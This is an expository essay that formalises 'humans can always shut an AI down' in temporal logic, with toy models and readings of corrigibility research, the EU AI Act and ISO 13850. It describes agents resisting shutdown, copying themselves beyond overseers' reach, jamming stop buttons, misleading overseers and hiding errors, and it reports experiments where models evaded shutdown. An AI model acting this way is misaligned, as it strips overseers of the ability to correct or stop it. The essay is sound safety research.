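# Specifying that humans can always shut an AI system down: trace, branching-time and hyperproperty formulations

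## The requirement, the terms and a small model to test them on

Lawmakers and AI developers require, in various wordings, that "it always remains possible for humans to intervene" in AI systems that act on their own. To check a system against this requirement, someone has to turn it into a specification, a statement exact enough that any system either meets it or does not. Computer scientists have several formal languages for writing specifications. The usual approach, which puts a condition on each execution of the system separately, suits this requirement badly because the requirement concerns what could have happened as well as what did.

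The log of a single execution does not show whether humans could always shut the system down. If an agent works through the night and nobody presses the stop button, its log may read the same whether the button worked all along or the agent disabled it at midnight. If someone presses the button at three o'clock and the agent shuts down, the log shows that a press worked at three, but not whether a press at one would have worked, or whether the agent would have stayed stoppable had it gone about its task differently. A failed press does not settle the matter either, since a second press might have succeeded.

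The legal versions are not much more exact. The European Union's AI Act requires that people can interrupt high-risk systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", as quoted in Perez's *The Law of Stop* (2026). Perez surveyed forty governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. He complains that such rules rarely settle who may stop a system, when, or what counts as a safe state. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists interruptibility among ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents.

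Researchers can recover some of what the log leaves out by cutting a recorded execution at a chosen point, inserting a stop request and seeing what the agent does next. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) did this 63,000 times in *ShutdownMod*, with seven models, on two sets of benchmark tasks and one set of real developer sessions. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.4% in the developer sessions. The highest single rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench 2. Some agents confirmed from its signature that the request was genuine and carried on anyway. These figures measure obedience, which is only part of the requirement. On the two benchmarks the test executed no task commands, so a model that ignored the request had no chance to make itself impossible to stop.

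### Corrigibility, and why an agent might resist

Corrigibility is the disposition of an AI system to accept correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating its overseers. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues introduced the term in *Corrigibility* (2015) and listed at least four requirements for a corrigible agent. It tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least to report the breakage. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new subsystems. This last requirement comes closest to the sentence about intervention, because the agent must preserve an ability whether or not anyone uses it.

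Shutdownability is narrower: the system shuts down when told to and does not interfere with whether it is told.

The reason to expect trouble is simple. An agent that pursues a goal will usually achieve more of it by staying switched on, so it has an incentive to avoid shutdown even if nobody gave it any wish to survive. Soares and colleagues study this in agents that maximise the expected value of a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes. In their model the agent acts once, the programmers press a button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The programmers have one function, U<sub>N</sub>, that scores the ordinary task and another, U<sub>S</sub>, that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two into a single function U that meets five desiderata:

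1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent the press.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or to bring about a press.
4. U gives it an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise the agent maximises U<sub>N</sub>.

The obvious combination uses U<sub>N</sub> if nobody presses the button and U<sub>S</sub> if somebody does. Soares and colleagues prove that this goes wrong if the reward for shutting down is too low or too high. For example, suppose the finished task is worth 10 and the programmers press with probability 0.5. The agent can mislead them, which reduces the task's value by 1 and lowers the probability of a press to 0.1. If shutting down on command scores 2, honest work has an expected score of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, while misleading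 the programmers has an expected score of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3, so the agent misleads them. If shutting down scores 20 instead, honest work has an expected score of 15. But if the agent can raise the probability of a press to 0.9 by giving up 1 of the task's value, its expected score is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9, so it tries to get itself switched off. That could be dangerous too, because the agent might behave alarmingly to make people press the button.

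Setting the shutdown reward equal to the best score available without a press removes both incentives in this example. It does not satisfy all five desiderata, and Soares and colleagues knew of no function that did. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can satisfy all five across a class of environments in which the agent can, among other things, shut itself off or tamper with its own reward. The proof applies to agents that maximise the discounted sum of one stream of reward.

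Researchers dispute how far the worry applies to real systems. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) starts from three conditions for shutdownability set out by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. He points out that an agent may have many goals, and that self-preservation may serve one of them but conflict with another, such as respect for what people want. Thorstad is also unpersuaded by the best-known experiment, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues told models, partway through a list of mathematics problems, that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the thirteen models evaded shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply cut that to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for OpenAI's o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4, and nothing in the task could have caused serious harm. These are fair objections to a forecast of catastrophe, but they matter less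 to someone writing a specification, who must define failure however rare it turns out to be.

### Runs, traces and the properties they have

A *run* is one complete execution of a system, represented as an infinite sequence of states. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) represents an execution that ends by repeating its final state forever, so a system that has shut down is off at every later step. A *trace* is the sequence of labels on a run's states, which is all that an observer can see of the run. Different states can carry the same label, so different runs can have the same trace.

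A *trace property* is a condition that each trace satisfies or violates regardless of the other traces, such as "the agent sends no email after the stop command". A system has the property if all its traces satisfy it.

There are two basic kinds of trace property. A *safety property* says that some bad thing never happens, and the rule about email is one. If a trace violates a safety property, it does so at a definite point, and nothing afterwards can undo the violation. A *liveness property* says that some good thing eventually happens, for instance that after a stop command the agent is eventually off. No finite stretch of a trace can violate this, because an agent that has ignored the command for a week might still comply tomorrow. Adding a deadline, as in "off within ten steps of the command", makes the requirement a safety property, since a violation is certain if the agent is still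 on after the tenth step. Alpern and Schneider proved that every trace property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property.

Their account of liveness can mislead readers interested in shutdown. They explain it by saying that the good thing "always remains possible", which is almost word for word the requirement about human intervention. The formal definition is weaker. It requires only that every finite sequence of states have *some* infinite continuation that satisfies the property, and the continuation may be any sequence of states, including one the system could never produce. "Eventually off" therefore counts as a liveness property even when the system is an agent that has permanently disabled its stop button, because "off" can be written as the next state whether or not the agent can reach it.

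The intended meaning requires a continuation that the system itself allows. Lamport's *Proving Possibility Properties* (1998) defines a *possibility property* as one of the form "it is always possible for P to happen eventually". A system has this property if any finite beginning of any of its runs can be continued so that P occurs afterwards and the whole is still a run of that system. Taking P to be "off" gives a first exact version of the requirement.

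Lamport argues that proving something is possible tests the mathematical model, because a good model has to allow the events that the real system cannot prevent. A user can always press the q key, for example, so the model should allow a q to appear on the screen. This test assumes we know which events the system cannot prevent, but with an AI agent we are asking whether it can prevent the stop command from taking effect. Ordinary software can raise the same question on a smaller scale. *Proving What's Possible* (2026), a Computer Things newsletter piece on formal methods, gives as its favourite example a man who cannot shut down his computer because the system preferences program keeps interrupting the shutdown.

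### Four formulas and how to read them

Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic. *Linear temporal logic*, or LTL, describes single traces and has four main operators:

- G p: p holds now and at every later step ("always").
- F p: p holds now or at some later step ("eventually").
- X p: p holds at the next step.
- p U q: q holds now or later, and p holds at every step until then ("until").

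The first formula is **G(press → F off)**, where "press" is the human's stop command. It means that whenever a human gives the stop command, the system is eventually off. In *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023) call this a response pattern, a very common kind of specification in which one event always leads to another. The formula places no constraint on traces that contain no stop command. A system in which no press can ever register therefore satisfies it trivially, so Computer Things recommends separately checking that the triggering event can occur.

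*Computation tree logic*, or CTL, describes the tree of possible futures from a state. It puts a path quantifier directly before each temporal operator, either A for "on all paths from here" or E for "on some path from here". The other three formulas are in CTL.

- **EF off**: "from here, some path leads to off."
- **AF off**: "from here, every path leads to off." In the textbook extracts reproduced by Farzan (2020), in *Computational Tree Logic (CTL)*, EF says that something holds potentially and AF that it is inevitable.
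- **AG EF off**: "from every state the system can reach, some path leads to off."

A condition of this sort on the tree of possible futures is a *branching-time property*. AG EF off expresses Lamport's "always possible" on the tree. It has the same form as Sogokon and colleagues' formula for "it is always possible for the robot to reach D", where D is a place on a floor plan. They add that LTL cannot express this requirement. CTL, in turn, cannot express "from some point on, the robot stays at D for ever", which LTL can express with F G. The larger logic CTL* can express both.

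Current practice leans towards LTL, which has no formula for this requirement. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of specification and verification for agents built on large language models, calls temporal logic the field's dominant specification language. It names six tools that produce or use LTL specifications and mentions CTL for only one of them, AgentVerify. Someone who uses one of the other five to specify human intervention will probably write the response pattern, and may not notice that it is a different requirement.

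A *hyperproperty* is a condition on the whole set of a system's traces, so it can compare one trace with another. An example, adapted from *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009), is "averaged over all runs, the time from stop command to shutdown is under one second". Whether a single slow shutdown is acceptable under this condition depends on how fast the others are.

### Three small models

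A system with three or four states is enough to distinguish these formulas. The models below are not taken from any published source, and whether each one satisfies a given formula follows from the definitions alone.

The *intact model* has three states, working, stopping and off, and starts in working. At each step the agent either keeps working or, if the human presses the button, moves to stopping. From stopping it goes to off and stays there. The *bypass model* adds a fourth state, bypassed, which the agent can enter from working and never leaves, for example by copying itself to a machine its overseers do not control. The *hidden-bypass model* differs from the bypass model only in one label.

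| Transition | What happens | Intact | Bypass | Hidden-bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| working → working | the agent carries on with its task | yes | yes | yes |
| working → stopping | the human presses | yes | yes | yes |
| stopping → off | the agent shuts down | yes | yes | yes |
| off → off | the agent stays off | yes | yes | yes |
| working → bypassed | the agent escapes the stop command | no | yes | yes |
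| bypassed → bypassed | the agent carries on, out of reach | no | yes | yes |

The labels are what an observer sees. The working state is labelled "working", the stopping state "press", and the off state "off". The bypassed state is labelled "bypassed" in the bypass model and "working" in the hidden-bypass model, so in the latter it looks the same as the working state. The label "press" appears only when a command takes effect. A human may press the button while the agent is in the bypassed state, but these models do not record it.

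The intact model satisfies G(press → F off), because stopping leads straight to off. It satisfies EF off, because the human can press. It does not satisfy AF off, because on one path nobody ever presses and the agent works forever. This is not a defect, since AF off would require the agent to shut down eventually even if its overseers wanted to leave it running. The intact model also satisfies AG EF off, because off is reachable from every state. From working there is a path to off through stopping, from stopping the next step is off, and in the off state the agent is already off.

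The bypass model also satisfies G(press → F off), since every press that registers still leads to off, and EF off, since the human might press before the agent reaches the bypassed state. AF off fails, as before. AG EF off holds in the intact model but fails here, because the agent can reach the bypassed state and no path leads from there to off. It is the only one of the four formulas that distinguishes the two models, so an engineer who checked only the response pattern, G(press → F off), would have passed both.

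The hidden-bypass model gets the same four verdicts as the bypass model, because "off" and "press" label the same states in both. In the bypass model, an observer can detect the bypass from any trace that contains "bypassed", and the safety property G ¬bypassed would rule it out. The hidden-bypass model has no such label. Its traces are either "working" for ever, or "working" for some number of steps, then "press", then "off" for ever, and those are exactly the traces of the intact model. Every LTL formula therefore has the same truth value in the hidden-bypass and intact models. Since the two models differ on AG EF off, no LTL formula is equivalent to it.

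## What "humans can always intervene" might mean

AG EF off is only one way to make "humans can always intervene" precise. There are at least five others, and a system can satisfy one but fail another. The list below is not taken from a published source, though most of its entries closely resemble ones in the literature on shutdown.

1. *Obedience*: shutdown always follows a stop command. **G(press → F off)**.
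2. *Availability*: the stop channel accepts a command in every state. **AG(press ∨ off ∨ EX press)**, where ∨ means "or": in every reachable state a command has just registered, the system is already off, or a command can register at the next step.
3. *Reachability*: from every state some path leads to off. **AG EF off**.
4. *Control*: the human has a strategy that forces off. **AG ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F off**: from every reachable state the human can act so that off follows whatever the agent does. The double brackets come from ATL, a logic of strategies.
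5. *Independence*: the agent does not influence whether the human gives the command. **Pr(press | a) = Pr(press | leave)** for every action a open to the agent, where "leave" means leaving the human's decision alone.
6. *Upkeep*: the agent keeps the stop mechanism working and repairs it if it breaks, also in systems it builds. **G(broken → F repaired)**, and every system the agent builds meets the same requirement.

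### Systems that meet one reading and fail another

The bypass model meets obedience but fails availability, since no press can register in the bypassed state. If the intact model is changed so that stopping leads back to working instead of to off, every command registers but the agent carries on. This changed model meets availability but fails obedience, reachability and control. Obedience and availability together are much stronger than either alone, because together they imply reachability. If a command can always register, and off always follows a registered command, then some path leads to off from every state.

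Reachability does not imply either of them. Suppose someone has cut the button's wire, but the agent can switch itself off at any step. Every state then has a path to off, so AG EF off is true even though the human cannot cause the shutdown. An engineer who picked this formula because it sounds like "always possible for humans to intervene" would approve a system that only the agent can shut down.

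Control depends on who chooses each transition as well as on which transitions exist. Suppose an agent can jam the button for one step at a time, so that a press registers only on a step without jamming. This model has the same transitions as the intact one, since either the agent carries on or a press registers and shutdown follows. Obedience, availability and reachability all hold, but the agent can jam the button at every step, so the human cannot force shutdown. Control implies reachability, because a human who can force the system off has a path to that state. Control does not imply obedience. If a machine may resume work after one press but always shuts down after two in a row, the human has control. But if someone presses once and gives up, the machine may never shut down, which violates G(press → F off).

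An agent whose stop button always works can still fail independence, for example by deleting an error from its progress report because the error would have led its overseer to press the button. An agent that has no contact with its overseers and ignores the button meets independence but fails obedience. The formula for independence is also too strict. Overseers ought to press the button when they see the agent doing something wrong, so the probability of a press should depend partly on what the agent does. A usable version has to distinguish honest evidence from concealment and persuasion.

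Suppose a fuse blows and the stop button is dead for an hour until the agent replaces the fuse. Upkeep holds, and so does reachability, because the system can still get from the dead button to shutdown through the repair. Availability fails for that hour. Conversely, upkeep can fail even when an agent obeys every command and leaves its overseers alone, if it starts a helper program that has no stop button.

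An example in *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) shows how training can push an agent from one of these failures into another. To reach a target on a grid, an agent has to cross a tile that sometimes sends a shutdown request. A button elsewhere on the grid disables such requests. With no further incentive, the agent goes straight to the target and refuses any request, which breaks obedience. If the designers forbid refusal, it detours to the button so that no request can arrive, which satisfies obedience but breaks availability. If they reward it for accepting requests, it loops back over the tile to set one off, which breaks independence. Hudson proposes a modified reward under which the agent goes straight to the target and accepts requests. The definition of corrigibility behind this proposal is itself a comparison, requiring that the agent's best actions stay the same whether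 or not goal updates sent through "designated channels" would take effect.

### Thornley's conditions and Thorstad's revision

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) describes the problem of designing agents that (1) shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, (2) do not try to prevent or cause the press, and (3) otherwise pursue goals competently.

The first condition is obedience, and the second is a form of independence. Thornley makes the second precise by comparing three actions. If the agent leaves the button alone, it expects a press with probability g. If it tries to prevent a press, the probability falls to f, and if it tries to cause one, the probability rises to h. These probabilities are the agent's own beliefs, so the condition concerns what the agent attempts. An agent that accidentally discourages its overseer from pressing the button has not violated it. The formula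 for independence, when read with the actual probabilities, counts such accidents too. This difference matters for testing because effects on people are easier to measure than attempts.

The third condition matches none of the six readings, but a specification needs something like it because a system that is off from the start satisfies all six.

Thornley also writes that an agent would be shutdownable if it had a button that was "always operational" and "within our control", and if it were "perfectly responsive" to that button. In the terms used here, these are availability, control and obedience, though "within our control" also implies that humans can press whenever they want to, which comes close to independence. The three numbered conditions do not mention a working button separately, so whether they cover a button that breaks on its own depends on what counts as a press. An agent that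 carries on after someone pushes a dead button violates the first condition if that push counts, but violates none of the conditions if only registered presses count, as in the intact and bypass models. Thornley leaves out upkeep deliberately, noting that corrigibility, as Soares and colleagues define it, goes beyond shutdownability by including repair of the button and the agent's conduct when it builds subagents.

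Thorstad changes these conditions in three ways. First, he makes them relative to circumstances C, because different shutdown behaviour may be desirable in different circumstances. Obedience then becomes G((press ∧ C) → F off), where ∧ means "and". Second, he replaces the button with a shutdown request, which may arrive in any form. Third, he drops the ban on causing requests, because he does not assume that it is bad for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. Independence then allows the agent to raise the probability of a request but not to lower it.

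The last change again permits the agent that Soares and colleagues worried about, which behaves alarmingly to get itself switched off. A specification could instead allow the agent to encourage shutdown only by reporting true facts, though that brings back the problem of distinguishing honest evidence from manipulation.

With the first change, what the requirement demands depends almost entirely on the choice of C. Thorstad wants to know whether shutdown problems support arguments for existential risk, so he takes C to be the circumstances in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. That suits his purpose but would make a poor engineering requirement, since an agent could refuse every ordinary stop request and still meet it. It would also be hard to check, because whether an agent's actions "would lead to" catastrophe depends on possible futures, which ordinary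 logs don't record. Someone has to judge it at the time, and if that is the agent, it can excuse any refusal by concluding that no catastrophe was coming.

### The Singapore Consensus, the AI Act and ISO 13850

The steering committee of the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists interruptibility as Principle 8 in its report on AI agents. The principle requires that operators "can safely pause, redirect, stop, and reverse" an agent's actions "at any point", and that the agent cannot tamper with their means of doing so.

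The sentence fits control better than reachability because it gives the ability to the operators. A path to off that only the agent can take would not satisfy it. "At any point" corresponds to the AG at the front of the formula. "Stop" corresponds to off, but the other three verbs need separate goals. Pausing requires a state from which the work can resume, and redirecting requires the agent to keep running under a new instruction, so a system that operators can only shut down satisfies just one of the four verbs. "Reverse" cannot hold at any point if it means undoing every effect. An agent cannot unsend an email, for example, and Bengio and colleagues themselves warn that actions may be irreversible. A specification therefore has to list the actions that operators should be able to undo.

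The clause on tampering is a separate requirement. If tampering is represented by a label, the requirement is a safety property of single runs, G ¬tampered. Under the accompanying guidance, developers should build shutdown mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, as privileges of the surrounding system. This is also the obvious defence against an agent that jams its shutdown button. One of the examples is Huawei's policy for HarmonyOS, which forbids agents from disabling "back" keys or the functions that end a process. The definition does not cover an agent that leaves the mechanisms alone but persuades the operators not to use them.

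The stop clause of the EU AI Act, paragraph 4(e) of the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to supply high-risk systems so that overseers can intervene in their operation or interrupt them, by a procedure that "allows the system to come to a halt in a safe state". Since the duty is to enable people, control is again the natural reading, but the wording also permits weaker ones. Read literally, "allows" requires only that a halt be possible, which is reachability, although the drafters presumably meant that pressing the button brings the halt about. The "or" between intervening and interrupting also leaves room for a system that accepts corrections but has no stop.

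The stop clause does not contain the word "always" or an equivalent, so availability has to come from paragraph 1, which requires effective oversight of systems "during the period in which they are in use". Paragraph 4(d), on overriding or reversing an output, does apply "in any particular situation". Points (a) and (b) of paragraph 4 concern the quality of the human's decision. Overseers must be able to understand and monitor the system, and to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output. These requirements serve the same end as independence, but they do so by preparing the human and do not restrain a system that misleads its overseers.

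Article 14 has no clause against tampering either. Recital 73, as reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, comes closer by stating that oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee constraints that "cannot be overridden by the system itself" and a system that is "responsive to the human operator". Recitals guide the interpretation of an EU law but do not bind anyone by themselves.

Few AI agents have to meet these requirements soon. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the laws listed in Annex I. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. The stop clause does not apply to agents that are not high-risk.

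Engineers of ordinary machinery use more exact wording. ISO 13850, published as ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), requires an emergency stop function that is "available and operational at all times", which is almost exactly availability. Once someone operates it, hazardous movements must stop "without any further intervention", which is obedience and rules out a machine that needs a second press. The function must also "override all other functions and operations" in every operating mode, and a single human action must be enough to start it. Together, these two requirements amount to control with a one-move strategy.

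ISO also requires that a stop stay in force until a human resets it, that no start command work on the stopped operations before then, and that the reset not itself start the machine. None of the six readings includes this requirement. It holds by construction in the intact model, because off leads only to off, but it may not hold in a real deployment. If a scheduler restarts an agent a minute after shutdown, the run still satisfies F off, so "off" in these formulas should mean "off until a human restarts it".

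A further clause requires a design in which the decision to press needs no "consideration of the resultant effects". This protects the human's freedom to decide in a way that independence does not. An operator who fears that a press will corrupt a hospital's records is not free to press, even if the agent has not tried to influence anyone. By contrast, Perez reports that California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Both demands are reasonable for agents that run important services, and a designer can meet both only by making shutdown safe in advance.

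### What the wording leaves open

The largest gap is the meaning of "off". Perez counts at least six places where someone could halt an agent: the model, its interfaces to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the underlying processors, and the power supply. Halting one of them can leave work running elsewhere. If the model stops producing output, other systems may still carry out instructions it has already issued. If the deployer cuts off a tool, the program may try another. A specification that attaches the label "off" to only one of these places can therefore be satisfied while the agent's task continues.

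ISO deals with the same difficulty in machines through the "span of control", the part of the machinery that a stop device covers. The span is the whole machine by default, and designers who choose a smaller one must define it clearly and make it identifiable. Designers must also choose between cutting the power at once and bringing the machine to a controlled stop before cutting it. The AI Act refers to a "safe state" without defining it or giving comparable detail. Cutting the power at once may be less safe than a controlled stop for an agent halfway through moving a database.

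Other clauses require someone to make judgements before any formula applies. Everything in paragraph 4 of Article 14 holds only "as appropriate and proportionate", a qualifier that serves the same purpose as Thorstad's C and is no more definite. "Request" and "designated channels" do not specify whose messages count or what form they must take. If any sentence from any person might be a stop command, a model cannot use "press" as a label. "At any point" depends on how finely the model divides time, since an agent may make many tool calls between two steps at which a command can register. In Thornley's model the agent shuts down immediately after a press, but neither Principle 8 nor Article 14 sets a time limit, and F off alone allows any finite delay.

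The choice of reading also determines which kind of property the specification expresses. Control requires a *strategic property*, which is a condition on what one party can bring about no matter what the others do. The trace, branching-time and hyperproperty definitions do not cover this kind of property.

| Reading | Kind of property | Clauses that ask for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Obedience | trace property | Thornley's first condition; Thorstad's version, within C; ISO's "without any further intervention" |
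| 2. Availability | branching-time property; a trace property if a label shows whether the channel is open | ISO's "at all times"; Thornley's "always operational" |
| 3. Reachability | branching-time property | "allows" in Article 14, taken literally |
| 4. Control | strategic property | "can" in Principle 8 of Bengio and colleagues; the duty to enable overseers in Article 14; ISO's "override" |
| 5. Independence | hyperproperty | Thornley's second condition; Thorstad's version, in one direction only |
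| 6. Upkeep | trace property for repairs; for systems the agent builds, the kind of whatever requirement they must meet | corrigibility as Soares and colleagues define it; recursive corrigibility in Hudson |

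## Why no formula about single runs says "always possible"

The hidden-bypass model already rules out an LTL formula equivalent to AG EF off, but its labels conceal the bypassed state. A formula about single runs would still fail if every state had its own label. A second argument shows this without a concealed state, and it covers every trace property, whatever language it is written in.

### Deleting the press transition

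A system has a trace property when the property holds on every one of its traces, so removing traces from the system cannot make the property fail.

Deleting the transition from working to stopping in the intact model gives the *no-press model*. Its agent starts in working and stays there, so its only trace is "working" forever. The intact model also has this trace, because the human may never press. Every trace property that holds in the intact model therefore holds in the no-press model too. But AG EF off holds in the intact model and fails in the no-press model, where no path leads to off, so no trace property is equivalent to AG EF off.

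The no-press model trivially satisfies the response pattern, G(press → F off). An engineer might add F press, "a press eventually occurs", to rule out a missing button. This rejects the no-press model, but it also rejects the intact model, where the human is free never to press. No other condition on single runs can separate the two models either, because both contain the trace "working for ever", and the no-press model has no other trace. A condition that rejects this trace rejects both models, and one that accepts it accepts the no-press model.

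Some trace properties do guarantee AG EF off, but only by requiring shutdown to happen. Suppose every system with a certain trace property satisfies AG EF off. Take any trace that satisfies the property and imagine a system that can produce only that trace. This system has the property, so it satisfies AG EF off. Because it has only one future, off must occur at or after every point of the trace. The property therefore implies GF off ("off occurs again and again"), which is equivalent to F off when off is permanent.

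The failure of AG EF off is not a trace property either. The bypass model fails it, while the intact model, which has fewer traces, satisfies it. Adding behaviour can therefore destroy the possibility of shutdown by opening an escape route, and removing behaviour can destroy it by disconnecting the button.

Lamport points out that this argument does not apply to a simpler kind of possibility, where the requirement is only that some action can always occur at the next step. This means the action is always "enabled", which he counts as a safety property. He can do so because he treats "enabled" as a fact about the current state. If the working state carries a label showing that a press can register, deleting the press transition removes the label, and the trace of the no-press model is no longer a trace of the intact model. One could label states with "off is reachable" in the same way, but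 assigning that label requires first working out whether AG EF off holds.

### Conditions that CTL cannot express

CTL also cannot express some properties of single runs, such as FG off, "from some point on, the system is off for good". The closest CTL formula is AF AG off, "every path reaches a state from which the system is off for ever, whatever happens". This is stronger, as another small model shows. An agent starts dormant, in a state labelled "off". At each step it may stay dormant or wake up to install an update, after which it retires to another state labelled "off" and never wakes again. Every run satisfies FG off, because the agent either stays dormant for ever or wakes once and then retires. AF AG off fails because, on the run where the agent stays dormant for ever, it could still wake at any step, so the run never reaches a state from which off is permanent.

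That rules out one candidate, and *"Sometimes" and "Not Never" Revisited* (Emerson and Halpern, 1986) rules out the rest. Emerson and Halpern construct two series of models. In every model of the first series, some path visits a P-state infinitely often, and in the second series no path does. No CTL formula of length *i* or less distinguishes the *i*-th model of the first series from the *i*-th model of the second. Every formula has finite length, so no CTL formula expresses "some path visits P infinitely often" or its negation, "on every path, P is false from some point on".

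The gap remains in the alternation-free mu-calculus, a larger logic into which CTL can be translated. Kupferman and Vardi (2005) showed in *From Linear Time to Branching Time* that a linear condition can be expressed in this logic exactly when a deterministic Büchi automaton can recognise it. Such an automaton reads a trace one step at a time, with only one possible next state at each step, and accepts if it enters a marked state infinitely often. It can recognise G(press → F off) by returning to its marked state whenever no press is awaiting a shutdown. CTL can express this condition too, as AG(press → AF off). The automaton cannot recognise FG off, because it would have to identify the moment from which the system is off for good, and no finite part of a trace is enough to determine that.

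CTL also cannot express strong fairness, which requires that a process that is ready to run infinitely often eventually runs. Obedience may depend on this condition. If the shutdown program has to compete with the agent's own processes for processor time, the stopping state can last for any number of steps, and G(press → F off) holds only if the scheduler does not starve the shutdown program forever. Lamport (1980), in *"Sometime" Is Sometimes "Not Never"*, wrote strong fairness as (FG ¬active) ∨ F chosen, meaning that either the process is never ready again after some point or the scheduler eventually picks it. If "chosen" is always false, this reduces to FG ¬active, so a logic that cannot express FG ¬active cannot express strong fairness.

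LTL can express both of these conditions but not AG EF off, so neither logic contains the other.

### What Lamport, Emerson and Halpern concluded for practice

Lamport had proved a version of both gaps in that 1980 paper. He read the same formulas both as statements about one sequence of events and as statements about a tree of possible futures. On one sequence, "sometime" and "not never" mean the same, because an event that is not "never" going to happen must happen at some time. On the tree, "sometime" means that the event happens in every future (AF), while "not never" means that it happens in at least one (EF). In the intact model, shutdown satisfies "not never" but not "sometime".

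He uses the subset argument, with two models that differ in one execution, to prove that "not never" has no linear equivalent. He counts a formula as valid in a model if it is true at every state, so in his setting "not never P" amounts to "always possibly P".

He concluded that branching time suits nondeterministic algorithms, where the machine is imagined to pursue all possibilities at once and one success is enough. For concurrent programs, in which several processes run side by side, he preferred linear time because only one of the possible orders of events actually occurs. He also preferred it because his branching logic could not express strong fairness, on which many correctness proofs depend, and did not support a common style of proof, in which one assumes that P never happens, derives a contradiction, and concludes that P eventually happens. Such a proof relies on the principle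 that P either happens at some time or never does. In his branching logic this principle becomes AF P ∨ AG ¬P, which is not always true. In the intact model, for example, shutdown is neither inevitable nor impossible. He knew that one logic could contain both of his, but thought it "misguided" to assume that a more expressive logic is better.

Emerson and Halpern accepted the theorems but rejected the conclusion, partly because they objected to the models. In Lamport's larger model, one execution stays in a state q forever and another goes from q to a P-state at the first step, but none stays in q for two steps and then goes to a P-state. No program whose future depends only on its current state behaves like that. Emerson and Halpern therefore proved the results again for ordinary transition systems. Their proof for possibility needed only two states, one without P that can loop or move on,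 and one with P. This two-state system is the intact model without its stopping state.

Their main complaint was that Lamport had compared two particular logics and drawn a conclusion about linear and branching time in general. They defined CTL*, in which A or E can stand before any linear formula. The proof principle then becomes A(F P ∨ G ¬P), which is always true, and a linear fairness condition needs only an A in front of it. A single CTL* specification can also require both that every press eventually leads to a permanent shutdown and that shutdown stays possible from every state:

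**A G(press → FG off) ∧ AG EF off**

CTL cannot express the part before the ∧, and LTL cannot express the part after it.

Emerson and Halpern found linear logics generally adequate in practice for verifying an existing program, because people usually want to know what holds on all its runs. They saw a need for branching time when a specification has to ensure that alternatives exist. In their example, several processes each serve a terminal. A process waits until its user types a character, then tries to enter a critical section to handle it. The user may or may not type, so a correct program must allow the process both to wait for ever and to try. The obvious linear formula, "the process waits for ever or eventually tries", is also satisfied by a degenerate program in which no process can wait for ever. Their specification therefore includes EG waiting and EF trying as separate requirements.

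A stop button has the same structure as the terminal, since the human must be able to press it and also able to leave it alone. In CTL this is AG(working → (EX press ∧ EG working)), which the intact model satisfies. Lamport's observation that only one order of events actually occurs matters little here, because the requirement is about an option that people may never use. Emerson and Halpern thought that being able to require such options was especially useful when a tool generates a program from its specification. If the tool also determines which events can occur, and the specification is only G(press → F off), it may well produce the no-press model.

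### Whether a condition on the whole trace set is enough

Trace properties can't express "always possible" because they apply to each trace separately, but a condition that compares traces might. Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2020) define a hyperproperty in *The Hierarchy of Hyperlogics* as a set of sets of traces, so any condition that depends only on which traces a system has is a hyperproperty.

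Lamport's 1998 definition of "always possibly P" becomes a condition of this kind when one applies it to traces instead of runs. With T for the system's set of traces and "off" for P, it reads:

**∀t ∈ T, ∀n, ∃t′ ∈ T: t′ has the same labels as t up to step n, and t′ is off at some later step.**

Since off is permanent in these models, it makes no difference whether step n itself counts as "later".

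This prefix-extension condition holds in the intact model, because after any number of "working" labels the trace can continue with "press" and then "off". It fails in the no-press model, where the prefix "working" has no such continuation. No trace property can hold in the intact model and fail in the no-press model. Lamport gives a linear-time definition of "always possibly P" for any one system, but it includes a description of that system's legal behaviours. Each system needs its own version, so the definition does not contradict the subset argument.

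The condition also fails in the bypass model, where no trace that begins "working, bypassed" ever reaches off. In the hidden-bypass model, the same run produces "working, working". The condition holds there because some trace begins this way and continues with "press" and "off", but that trace comes from a different run, in which the agent never entered the bypassed state. Since the intact and hidden-bypass models have the same traces, every other hyperproperty also holds in both models or in neither.

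| Model | G(press → F off) | Prefix-extension condition | AG EF off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | holds | holds | holds |
| No-press | holds, because no press occurs | fails | fails |
| Bypass | holds | fails | fails |
| Hidden-bypass | holds | holds | fails |

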